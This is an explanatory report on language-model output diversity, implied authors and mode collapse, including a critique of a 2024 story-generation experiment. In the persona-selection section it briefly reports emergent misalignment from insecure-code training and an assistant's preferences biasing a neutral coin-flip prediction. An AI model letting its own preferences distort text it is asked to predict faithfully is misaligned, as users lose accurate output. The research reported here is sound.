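# Whether the Rare Outputs of a Language Model Are Distinct Perspectives, and What Is Lost When Training Removes Them

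## How a language model's output is distributed, and what an implied author is

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. If someone sends it the same request a hundred times, such as "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper", typically many of the stories will be much alike and a few will be odd. This report is about whether those odd stories read as the work of different kinds of author or are only mistakes and rewordings of the usual story. It is also about what disappears when the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant makes them even rarer.

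### From next tokens to whole texts

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling program draws one, the token joins the text, and the step repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps. For a prompt x and an output y of n tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

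The output distribution consists of these products, one for each text the model could produce for that prompt, and they sum to one.

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the text gets longer. A 300-word story is about 400 tokens, and if each token had a probability of 0.9, the story would have a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. Almost any single story is therefore rare, even a dull one. The "tail" means the many outputs that each have low probability for a given prompt. For a prompt like "Name a colour", one could list them. For stories, the term is useful only when one groups similar texts and adds up their probabilities. Stories in which an old man keeps the lamp burning through a storm might together have most of the probability, and stories in the form of an insurance claim about the lamp might have one part in ten thousand.

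### Temperature and top-p

The sampling program controls how often a model's rare outputs appear, even when the model itself is unchanged. Its two main settings are temperature and top-p.

Temperature reshapes the probabilities at each step. The model's raw scores for the tokens, u₁, u₂ and so on, become probabilities by the formula

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

where t is the temperature. At t = 1 the model's own probabilities stand. A lower t moves probability towards the likeliest tokens, and a higher t flattens the distribution and lifts the unlikely ones. The order of the tokens stays the same throughout.

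Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, cuts instead of reshaping. The program sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains. Suppose that a model, having produced "The keeper's name was", offers just three names:

| Setting | Thomas | Elias | Ingrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut | 70% | 20% | 10% |
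| Temperature 0.5, no cut | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Temperature 2, no cut | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 78% | 22% | 0% |

The number of tokens that top-p keeps depends on the context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts "2 + 2 =", after which only "4" remains, with "I enjoy eating", after which more than fifty tokens may. It gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for p. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls top-p the default in deployed chat systems and applies temperature first. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) reverses the order, choosing the nucleus from the model's probabilities and then applying temperature within it. The order can determine whether a rare token is available to sample. With a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.9, "Ingrid" keeps its 20% chance if temperature is applied first, but has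 no chance if the cut is made first.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced the method in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They found that sampling from the full distribution of OpenAI's GPT-2 produced incoherent text, and they blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, which together received too much probability. If bad tokens hold 1% of the probability at every step, a 400-token story has less than a 2% chance of avoiding them all. GPT-2 is small and old, so these results are weak evidence of how much of a current model's tail is junk. Even with GPT-2, the method removed good tokens along with bad ones. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of the words "My name", after which GPT-2 gave "is" a probability of 0.96. A top-p of 0.95 then removes "was", which is also a valid next word.

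Top-p directly excludes unlikely tokens, not unlikely texts. If a story takes a 10% option at ten successive points, the probability of that sequence of choices is one in ten billion, yet the tokens can all be in the nucleus. Rare stories can therefore still be generated, as long as every token is in the nucleus. A user who controls the sampling settings can also restore whatever sampling removes by changing them, whereas further training changes the probabilities themselves.

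### The stages of training

The first stage is pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the model to give more probability to each token that actually came next. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, and models from 2023 trained on more than two trillion. A model scores best when its probabilities match how often each continuation follows, so an unusual continuation should keep its small probability. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions.

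The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), applies the same arithmetic to a much smaller set of example prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, describes how OpenAI used SFT to teach InstructGPT, its 2022 adaptation of GPT-3, to follow instructions from labelled examples of preferred exchanges between two speakers.

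Preference training then works from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which of several answers people prefer. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

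Many developers add reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, mainly for mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is the usual order of the stages, though developers repeat and interleave them. Pretraining pushes the model to reproduce the full range of its text in the right proportions, while training on a reward pushes it towards whichever answer scores highest. A plain score gives no extra credit for a different good answer next time.

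### Real author, implied author, narrator

To ask whether a rare story comes from a different kind of author, we need a sense of "author" that can apply to a machine's text. Literary theory offers the implied author, a term the critic Wayne Booth introduced in 1961 for the author whom a reader reconstructs from the text. Seymour Chatman's *Story and Discourse* (1978) distinguishes the implied author from the real author, who wrote the text, and from the narrator, the voice that tells the story, if it has one. Chatman describes the implied author as "the principle that invented the narrator", along with everything else in the work.

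A story's narrator, a lighthouse keeper, boasts that he has never slept on duty, but mentions in passing that he woke to find a ship on the rocks. The implied author is the person the reader infers behind the keeper, who arranged those two facts, finds the boast pitiable, and trusts the reader to notice the contradiction. The real author's next story may be solemn and pious, and so have a different implied author.

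Chatman takes from Booth the example of the novelist Henry Fielding, whose books have different implied authors. The implied author of *Jonathan Wild* worries about public affairs and unchecked ambition, that of *Amelia* is solemn and sententious, and that of *Joseph Andrews* is facetious and carefree. An implied author's beliefs can also differ from the real author's. In his entry on the implied author in the living handbook of narratology, Wolf Schmid points out that Tolstoy's late works imply an author more convinced of Tolstoy's ideas than Tolstoy was, and that Dostoevsky showed a remarkable understanding in his novels of ideologies he attacked in his journalism.

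Chatman holds that a work always has an implied author, even when it has no single real one. His examples are Hollywood films written by committee, folk ballads, and text that a computer generates from random numbers. So one can ask how many implied authors a model's stories have without deciding whether the model believes or intends anything. A prompt that asks for a story told by a fisherman's daughter may change the narrator but leave the implied author unchanged, just as a novelist can give a child's view of events in an adult's sentences.

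A model might imitate many implied authors because its pretraining text comes from many people, and the next word depends on who is writing. After "Wind NNW, lamp lit 16.40", a keeper's log and a parody of one continue differently. A model that picks up such cues and uses them throughout the page predicts better than one that averages over all writers. This makes wide imitation likely but doesn't prove it, since a model could learn the surface of many styles and attach the same outlook to all of them. Hamilton makes a related argument that discordant sources in the training data gave early models incoherent personalities, which were a nuisance in conversation but useful for drawing literature from several perspectives. He tested whether later training removes this ability.

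The handbook reports that some critics find the concept of the implied author superfluous or hopelessly vague. One objection, that Booth and his successors never showed how to identify the implied author of a given text, bears directly on measurement. Schmid's own definition makes the implied author depend partly on the reader. The signs are in the text, but each reader weighs them differently, and each reading yields its own implied author. Researchers therefore can't count implied authors directly in a set of stories, so they count something else and argue that it is a proxy.

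### Measuring how varied a set of outputs is

The surprisal of an output is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log₂ P(y | x), in bits. An answer with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Surprisals add up over the tokens of a text, so long texts have high totals, and researchers usually report the average per token or its exponential, the perplexity. Surprisal measures only how improbable a text is under the model that scores it, so an original thought and a typing error can have the same surprisal.

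Entropy is the average surprisal over the whole distribution:

H = −Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x)

The three possible names for the keeper have an entropy of 1.16 bits at temperature 1. Raising 2 to that power gives an effective number of names, 2.2, meaning that the uneven choice among three names is about as open as an even choice among 2.2. At temperature 0.5, the effective number falls to 1.4. Entropy treats all distinct strings as equally different, so "the old keeper" and "the elderly keeper" add as much variety as "the old keeper" and "the drowned keeper" at the same probabilities. For stories, researchers can't sum over all possible texts, so they have to estimate entropy from samples.

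Most studies of longer outputs turn to embeddings for this reason. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a separate model computes for a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings, cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), is 1 when they point the same way. The mean pairwise cosine distance over n outputs is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

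Three stories with cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 between them have distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and so D = 0.2.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, uses the same similarities but returns an effective number of different outputs. One puts the similarity of every pair into an n × n table K, with 1 for each output compared with itself, divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which sum to one. Then

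Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all n outputs are identical the score is 1, and if they have nothing in common it is n.

Two sets of stories can have the same mean pairwise distance but very different Vendi scores. Suppose the first set has fifty copies of one text and fifty copies of another, wholly unlike the first. Its mean pairwise distance is about 0.505. A second set of a hundred different stories, each at a distance of 0.505 from every other, has the same mean. The Vendi score is 2 for the first set and about 20 for the second.

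*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items. Su and colleagues varied the number of categories in a set, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how far apart the categories were, then checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. For mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, average agreement with the true order was about half as high on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data, and they advise against using it. The Vendi score did better on the same sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. No measure responded to only one of the three properties. The test used single sentences, so it doesn't show whether the ranking holds for whole stories.

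The Vendi score also has a weakness for studying tails, because rare kinds of output add little to it. If 90 outputs are of one kind and 10 are of a completely different kind, the score is only 1.38. With 99 and 1, it is 1.06. If training removed the one odd output, the score would fall to 1.00, a change that could easily be mistaken for noise. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores, in which those of lower order give rare kinds more weight. Any variety raises these scores, even nonsense, and Friedman and Dieng recommend using a measure of quality alongside the Vendi score.

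Any measure computed from embeddings depends on which texts the embedding model places close together. Su and colleagues tested mean pairwise distance on sentences while varying the number of categories or the balance between them. On the same sentences, it did badly with one model of meaning and reasonably with another. They also found that embeddings built to register style failed to capture differences in meaning. A general-purpose embedding mixes topic, format and viewpoint in one list of numbers. An essay for closing a lighthouse and an essay against it share most of their vocabulary and may lie close together, while two versions of the same argument, one in prose and one in bullet points, may lie further apart. If the mean distance between a model's answers drops after training, that could be because the model stopped taking one side of the question or because it stopped using bullet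 points.

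## When a rare output is a distinct perspective

An embedding measure can't tell a lost viewpoint from a lost bullet point, because nothing in it stands for the author of a text. The mixture account adds such a term. It treats a model's output distribution as a blend of the distributions of many kinds of author. For a prompt x and an output y,

P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) × P(y | a, x)

where a is a kind of author, P(a | x) is that kind's weight given the prompt, and P(y | a, x) is the probability that such an author would answer the prompt with y. The first line of a keeper's log puts nearly all the weight on people who keep logs. "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper" fits sentimental storytellers, satirists and local historians, so the weight spreads across them.

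### How a model could learn the mixture

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on a toy case, an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, who lists ten propositions they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small language model on them, without labels showing who wrote each one.

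Of the articles the model then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A simple classifier identified the type of author from the model's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for A-type articles, the model produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. The model had therefore learned something that worked like the variable a and controlled the output. The 36% is harder to interpret because it doesn't distinguish articles that reflect an author with contradictory beliefs from articles that begin as A-type and make a B-type claim by mistake.

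As Andreas points out, information about the author enters bit by bit as the model samples tokens, so the author isn't fixed at the start. After "The best evidence that rutabagas are", the text could still come from a cookery writer. If the next word is "sentient", a plausible continuation has to fit the other beliefs of someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient. Each token changes how probable each author is, and one unlikely token can shift most of the probability to a rare author.

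Andreas also reviews a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues found such a variable in a model trained on the text of 82 million real Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and forcing it to one extreme or the other made the model generate praise or complaints. However, a favourable attitude is only one component of a stance, and much less than an implied author. Andreas calls the general picture a simplification because training text also includes passages that people wrote with no particular purpose and passages that machines produced.

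### Equal probabilities, different sources

Suppose that for the lighthouse prompt a sentimental storyteller has 80% of the weight and a trade-union pamphleteer has 2%. The pamphleteer opens one story in ten with the keeper's wages. The storyteller, once in 400 stories, doubles a word and opens with "The old keeper climbed the the stairs". If no other author uses either opening, their probabilities are

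wages: 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

doubled word: 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.002

Both openings have a surprisal of about 9 bits, and an unusual rewording of the storyteller's normal first line could have the same. Surprisal therefore can't be used to tell which opening is a distinct perspective and which are errors or paraphrases.

Each opening appears in about 20 of 10,000 stories. The 20 that open with wages are among about 200 stories by the pamphleteer, and the other 180 start differently but also treat the keeper as an underpaid worker. The 20 with a doubled word are among 8,000 stories by the storyteller and otherwise resemble the rest. A story that opens with wages is also likely to mention the employer and the rent again, while one with a doubled word continues as the usual tale. A perspective is a pattern that persists through a text, so a single odd sentence is weak evidence of one.

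Errors also occur outside the tail. In one of Andreas's examples, from an early OpenAI model, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it for them in childhood. No coherent author would write this, but Andreas produced it by taking the most likely token at every step.

### Dividing the entropy

If one can group texts by author, their entropy divides into two parts:

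H(Y) = H(Y | A) + I(Y; A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the outputs for one prompt. H(Y | A) is the average entropy that remains once the kind of author is known. I(Y; A), the mutual information, is the average number of bits a text gives about which kind of author wrote it.

If two authors are equally likely, and each has four equally likely openings that the other never uses, then each of the eight openings has a probability of one in eight, or 3 bits of information. Knowing the author leaves four possible openings, or 2 bits, so the other bit identifies the author. The table compares this case with three variations.

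| Case | Total bits | Within each author | About the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal authors, four openings each | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One author removed | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both authors kept, two openings each | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both authors kept, weights of 98% and 2%, four openings each | 2.14 | 2 | 0.14 |

Removing an author and halving each author's openings both cut the effective number of openings from eight to four, so a researcher who measures only the total would report the same loss of diversity for both. But removing an author leaves only texts with the same implied author, while halving the openings keeps both authors, each with fewer openings. Changing the authors' weights to 98% and 2% loses nearly as many bits as removing an author, although it deletes nothing.

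### Dominance, unresponsiveness and repetition

People who say a model has lost its variety may mean any of three things. Dominance means that the model almost always writes in its default voice when the prompt doesn't specify an author. The pamphleteer's voice might fall from one story in 50 to one in 50,000, yet be unchanged when a prompt calls for it. Unresponsiveness means that the model can't write in another voice even when a user asks for it. If asked for the pamphleteer's story, it writes the storyteller's story with the word "union" in it. Repetition means that the model keeps the same number of voices but has fewer plots, images and phrasings in each.

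The plain lighthouse prompt can't separate dominance from unresponsiveness, because a model that can write as the pamphleteer but rarely does gives almost the same stories as one that no longer can. To tell them apart, researchers have to request each author and measure how much the story depends on the request. If R is the requested author, chosen evenly from two, and Y is the story, the mutual information I(Y; R) is 1 bit when the two requests produce entirely separate sets of stories and 0 when the request makes no difference. Even 1 bit doesn't show that the perspectives differ, because a model would also reach it if its only change were to add the word "union" when asked for the pamphleteer. Someone still has to judge whether the stance changed along with the vocabulary.

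### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the mixture account to training in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog. They credit the idea to Andreas, among others. They use "persona" to mean a character that a model has learned to simulate, whether a real person, a fictional one or a robot. In their formal version, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about the Assistant, the character who answers the user. Each later training example acts as evidence that shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predict the wanted answer. The result is still a distribution, and the text of a conversation can shift it again.

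If the storyteller and the pamphleteer start out equally likely, and each example of a wanted answer is ten times as likely to come from the storyteller, three examples make the odds 1,000 to 1 in the storyteller's favor. The way the pamphleteer writes hasn't changed. Training that worked only by this kind of updating would therefore make the storyteller dominant without making the model unresponsive to prompts or either voice repetitive. A prompt 1,000 times as likely to come before a pamphleteer's text as before a storyteller's would make the odds even again.

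Marks and colleagues consider pure updating somewhat too strong a description of what happens. As evidence for it, they report that their trained models still behave much like base models outside the chat format. Given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the line as part of a programming notebook file instead of writing a poem. As evidence against it, they describe a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the user flips a coin to decide whether to ask about a dice problem (heads) or for help poisoning a city's water (tails). The model had to continue the user's words, and it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, its base model typically stayed near an even split.

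The Assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues offer "persona leakage" as one explanation, meaning that the Assistant's traits become more likely to appear in everything the model generates. In fiction, leakage would make the model partly unresponsive to the user's request. A user could still get the pamphleteer, but with some of the Assistant's manners.

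A persona differs slightly from an implied author. Marks and colleagues note that generating a story about two former colleagues who want the same job requires a model of both characters and of the story's implicit author. A story written in a chat has one more layer, because the Assistant is a character too, and the story's implied author may resemble the Assistant or someone the Assistant imitates. One writer can have several implied authors, as Fielding did. So a model that always plays the same Assistant could in principle still produce stories with many implied authors, if that Assistant is a good enough mimic.

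Some evidence suggests that style and knowledge change together, as they should if both belong to a kind of author. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by giving the United States 38 states. They also cite models that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code. In the online discussion of the essay, a commenter objected that much of this evidence would have looked equally supportive if the results had been the opposite. If the models had stayed benign, one could have argued that most people who write insecure code are merely careless. A co-author replied that the code looked too blatant to be mere carelessness. The commenter disputed this but conceded that the bird-name result was harder to explain away. As the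 commenter suggested, predictions made before the experiments would be better evidence than later explanations.

### The argument that alignment costs a model its implied authors

Hamilton concludes that models with mode collapse become unable to take on many perspectives. The argument is strongest with four premises:

1. A base model can continue text in the manner of many kinds of author.
2. When the prompt leaves the author open, the base model spreads its weight over several of them.
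3. Training as an assistant moves nearly all of that weight to one voice, because it keeps rewarding the same kind of answer. This is a claim of dominance.
4. The same training stops prompts from bringing the other voices back. This is a claim of unresponsiveness.

If all four hold, the model has lost implied authors, and no change of prompt will recover them. This argument doesn't depend on whether the model repeats itself. If a study found that each voice now has fewer plots, that would be a real loss, but we still wouldn't know whether any voice had disappeared.

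Without the claim of unresponsiveness, the argument supports only a much weaker conclusion, that the model has kept its implied authors but users have to ask for them. I(Y; A) for the plain prompt may still be close to zero. This matters in practice because a user has to think of the pamphleteer before requesting one, and rare outputs are useful partly because nobody thought of them beforehand.

The argument doesn't require preference training to be the cause. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 online essay, originally named RLHF as the cause in its title. Its author added a correction after several sources reported that the OpenAI model it discussed, text-davinci-002, had not been trained with RLHF.

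Base models may already favour certain outputs before fine-tuning, which casts doubt on the premise about how they distribute probability. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on about a thousand examples of instructions and answers. Thirty of these demonstrated metaphors without using any of the five test topics or the images the model might choose for them. The fine-tuned model had a clear favourite image for four of the five topics. They then added a single example that compared time to a sandwich, but the model did not adopt the image, and 48% of its metaphors for time used a river. It could learn an implausible new image when the training data contained five to seven copies of the example. They also got base models to converge by prompting alone, and they conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies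 preferences from pretraining.

Metaphors don't reliably distinguish authors, since the storyteller and the pamphleteer might both call time a river. The mixture account also allows base models to converge under some prompts, because a prompt that resembles an exchange with an assistant gives more weight to assistant-like authors. But given this result, the common practice of comparing an assistant with an imagined base model that represents every author fairly will overstate what training removed.

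### When the authors are neither discrete nor observable

The example with eight openings assumed two known authors. Nobody has a list of authors for a real model, and the formula holds for any grouping of texts, including by topic or format. All 3 bits are about the author if each opening has a different author, but none are if one author wrote all eight. The openings have the same probabilities in every case, so the output distribution alone can't determine how many bits are about the author.

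Which kind of loss we count also depends on how we group the outputs. If we treat the storyteller as four storytellers with one opening each, then what looked like repetition is the loss of some of those storytellers. Some of the sources a model imitates aren't authors in any useful sense. For example, another commenter on the persona selection model pointed out that base models can also simulate financial market data.

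Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, replace the sum over authors with an integral over a continuous persona state, which removes the need to count authors. They divide generation into selection, which sets the state, and realization, which turns it into text. They say this division describes what the model does and needn't correspond to separate parts of the network. Selection is hidden, so they classify visible behaviour, such as whether the model asks a question or answers one. They study a professional assistant rather than a writer of fiction.

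The equation also assumes that a persona instruction affects the text only through the persona state. That assumption would fail if the instruction added the word "union" to a story but left its outlook unchanged, because the text would have changed while the persona state stayed the same.

Despite this objection, researchers can fix a grouping in advance, either by the author each prompt requests or by readers' judgement, and apply it to a model's outputs before and after training. If I(Y; A) falls, the texts separate those groups less well than before, even if another scholar would have drawn the groups differently. Researchers can't conclude anything from this about authors outside the grouping.

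The other part is persistence, which one can measure without identifying the authors. Suppose the two authors in the example also have four endings each, with none in common, and choose them independently of the opening. The opening then gives 1 bit of information about the ending, because it reveals the author. Removing one author reduces this to zero, while halving both authors' openings and endings leaves it at 1 bit. A doubled word in the first line adds nothing, since it doesn't help predict the last line. Topic and format also persist through a text, so the stories must share both before any remaining information can count as evidence of a perspective. With that control, the test works even if the two authors have some openings and endings in common. The information then falls below 1 bit, but it reaches zero only when nothing in the openings helps predict the endings.

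## The 2024 test of storytelling across three OpenAI models

Hamilton chose the groups in advance. He asked three OpenAI models for stories by authors who differed in education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender, and checked whether the stories changed with the request. Newer models have long since replaced all three, but later work on the variety of machine-written stories still cites the experiment.

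### The models and the prompts

All three models descend from InstructGPT. The oldest, davinci-instruct-beta, had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. OpenAI added RLHF for text-davinci-003. The newest, gpt-3.5-turbo, had further fine-tuning for conversation and ran the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Hamilton treats each model as more aligned than the one before it.

Each prompt combined one option from every row of this table:

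| Part of the prompt | Options |
|---|---|
| Wording | "you are"; "write in the style of" |
| Education | no education; educated; not specified |
| Orientation | straight; queer; not specified |
| Ethnicity | white American; Black American; not specified |
| Gender | cisgender male; cisgender female; not specified |
| Implied reader | single person; group of people; not specified |
| Type of story | story; political allegory; folktale |

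That makes 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 prompts. Hamilton collected one story per prompt from each model, for a total of 4,374. He set the temperature to 1.0 and the maximum length to 400 tokens, or about 307 words. One of the simpler prompts was "You are an American man. Write a 250 word story."

The experiment is mainly a test of unresponsiveness, which is how alike the stories are when the prompts differ. It can't measure within-model diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, because it has only one story per prompt. Only 18 of the 1,458 prompts leave all four demographic features open.

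### How BERTopic sorts stories into topics

Hamilton analysed the stories with BERTopic, a program that groups similar texts without a list of topics to look for. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, describes three independent stages: embedding, clustering and labelling. In the standard version, which BERTopic's *Hyperparameter Tuning* guide documents, clustering takes two steps, so the whole procedure has four:

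1. An embedding model computes an embedding for each story.
2. An algorithm called UMAP compresses each embedding, by default to five numbers, while trying to keep similar stories close together.
3. A second algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense regions where many stories lie close together. Each dense region becomes a topic, and by default it needs at least ten stories. Stories in sparse regions are outliers and get no topic.
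4. The program treats all the stories in a topic as one long document and labels the topic with its most characteristic words.

The score of a word w in topic c is

score(w, c) = f(w, c) × ln(1 + A / f(w))

where f(w, c) is how often the word occurs in that topic, f(w) is how often it occurs in all topics together, and A is the average number of words per topic. Suppose A is 10,000, and "Amara" and "said" each occur 100 times in a topic. If "Amara" occurs nowhere else, it scores about 462. If "said" occurs 2,000 times overall, it scores about 179, so "Amara" ranks higher in the label.

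Hamilton set BERTopic to determine the number of topics automatically, ignore very common English words, and allow phrases of up to three words. The last two settings affect only the topic labels. He doesn't report the minimum topic size or the embedding model, and it is unclear whether he ran BERTopic once on all the stories or separately for each model. If he ran it separately with the default minimum, any kind of story that made up less than about 0.7% of a model's output could not have formed a topic. The analysis could miss a rare author whose stories were among the outliers.

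### Why more topics meant more repetition

BERTopic found more topics in the stories by gpt-3.5-turbo than in those by the two older models. It found no coherent topic in most of the stories by each older model, and the topics it did find had labels such as "said", "just" and "know". The labels for gpt-3.5-turbo were much more specific, such as "kofi, tree, village, man" and "people, chosen ones, leader".

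BERTopic assigns a story to a topic only if enough other stories resemble it, so stories with little in common mostly end up as outliers. Hamilton therefore took the extra topics as a sign that gpt-3.5-turbo kept returning to the same material rather than writing more varied stories, and he checked this by reading some of them. The names Amara, Rachel and Mary appeared only in its stories or more often there than in the other models' stories. Its recurring topics came from prompts with all the different demographic descriptors. Hamilton concluded that the model did not appear to adjust its stories to the requested author.

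He states this conclusion more strongly in the abstract, where he treats the failure as complete, than in the discussion, where he describes gpt-3.5-turbo as "on the threshold of failing to generalize over the author".

The appendix prints the models' stories for two of the prompts. For the American man, davinci-instruct-beta wrote a first-person story about someone who works on his car engine and then kisses his roommate. Both later models wrote in the third person about a man called John. One John is embarrassed after staring at a woman through her window, and the other sits tired at his desk, thinking of his wife and kids. The second prompt asked for a folktale by a white American. davinci-instruct-beta set its tale near an abandoned subway, where a voice warns of "hootin' hoots". text-davinci-003 wrote about Mei, who lives in a small Chinese village, and gpt-3.5-turbo wrote about Aria,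 who sings to a sad tree until its leaves grow back.

These examples fit the claim that the later models are blander, but they can't show whether the demographic request made a difference. A white American author could write about Mei or Aria, since the prompt specifies the author but not the setting. Showing a difference would require comparing these folktales with several that the same models wrote when the prompt specified a Black American author.

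### What the number of topics can't establish

The number of topics first rises and then falls as stories become more repetitive. Suppose a model writes 1,458 stories and BERTopic groups them perfectly:

| Stories | Topics found | Stories with a topic |
|---|---|---|
| All unlike one another | 0 | 0% |
| Forty plots, equally common | 40 | 100% |
| Two plots, equally common | 2 | 100% |

The share of stories with a topic measures repetition better than the topic count does, so Hamilton's stronger evidence is his observation that most of the older models' stories had no topic. However, he gives no percentages and reports no significance test. Random variation between stories is probably a smaller problem than the choice of minimum topic size and embedding model, which could change the result. With 1,458 stories per model, a difference between 45% and 55% would be more than five standard errors.

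Some of the extra topics may also come from gpt-3.5-turbo following its prompts more reliably than the older models did. A third of the prompts asked for folktales and a third for political allegories. A model that follows them will write hundreds of folktales that resemble one another, so its stories will be less scattered than those of a model that often ignores the request. The topic with Kofi, a tree and a village looks like folktales, and the one with chosen ones and a leader could well be political allegory.

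Hamilton could have tested this by counting how many stories in each topic came from each option for ethnicity, gender or story type, since each option appears in 486 prompts per model. If a third of the Kofi stories came from prompts for a Black American author, the request made no difference to that topic. If 80% did, the model was responding to the request, though perhaps with a stereotype. Hamilton reports only that he found all the descriptors among the recurring topics, which would be true in either case.

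A story can also be an outlier because it makes no sense. In the folktale by davinci-instruct-beta, the heroine's jeans are so new and crisp that they are tearing, and she is walking downtown and soon after is in the back of a building. These oddities could reflect an unusual author's style or the model's failure to keep the story coherent. *GENIE* (2026), a method for scoring how novel a story is, discards the least coherent stories before scoring because they can seem highly novel. Hamilton describes no such filter, so the older models' stories may be more varied partly because they contain more errors.

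Even so, the choice of clustering settings can't easily explain why names repeated across more than a thousand different prompts. There is reasonably good evidence that gpt-3.5-turbo repeated itself more than its predecessors, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't write as different authors.

### Topic as a stand-in for voice

Hamilton assumes that stories that share a lot of vocabulary have a similar implied author. But BERTopic relies on embeddings, so it would probably put a pious tale about Kofi's tree and a parody of it in the same topic. It would also probably put one author's stories about a tree and an office in different topics. If all of gpt-3.5-turbo's village stories also had the same moral outlook, that would be evidence of a single implied author, but someone would have to read them to find out.

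A topic model can also miss repetition. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and David Mimno looked for a set of stock names, jobs and places in the 78,958 stories that the Allen Institute for AI used in the later training of its OLMo 3 model. A topic model with ten topics spread the stories containing these words over many topics, including fan fiction and toilet humour, instead of collecting them in one. The model was of an older kind than BERTopic, and ten topics were too few for fine distinctions. Still, a topic model may not group stories that share a motif but otherwise differ.

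*GENIE* separates some of what a topic mixes together. For each prompt, a language model generates questions about the stories and assigns each question to one of six features: agent, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere or style. For a story d, a question q and a comparison set of N other stories,

novelty(d, q) = (1 / N) × Σ dissimilarity between d's answer to q and each other story's answer

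Each feature's score is the average over its questions, so a story can be unusual in its setting but ordinary in its perspective. But only 79 of the 1,032 questions are about perspective, and most of those cover point of view, such as whether the story is in the first person. Point of view belongs to the narrator, so this method doesn't measure implied authors either.

### What might have caused the repetition

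Hamilton blames "overalignment" and suggests that GPT-2 or GPT-3 would represent demographic groups more accurately than gpt-3.5-turbo, but he tested neither of them, nor any other base model. His experiment compares three fine-tuned models, so it can't show how much variety any of them lost in fine-tuning.

Hamilton reports that most stories by both davinci-instruct-beta, which didn't have RLHF, and text-davinci-003, which did, had no coherent topic. The contrast he describes came with gpt-3.5-turbo, which in his account differed by having more training for conversation. If RLHF were the main cause, one would expect a large change between the first two models. Their results don't rule it out, however, because the two also came from different base models, and that difference could have hidden an effect.

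gpt-3.5-turbo also takes its prompts in a chat format, so the model writes each story as the Assistant's reply to a user. On the persona selection model, that format alone should favour the Assistant's voice, even in a model whose other voices are intact. Hamilton lists all three models at 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI charged about a tenth as much for gpt-3.5-turbo, which makes an equal size doubtful. The repetition may therefore have come from the conversational training, the format, the size or some other change.

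### Mode collapse before 2024

A researcher writing as Janus reported mode collapse in a large language model before Hamilton did, though Hamilton wrote that he knew of no earlier report. Janus published the essay, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, on 8 November 2022. It is about text-davinci-002, which OpenAI released between the first two of Hamilton's models.

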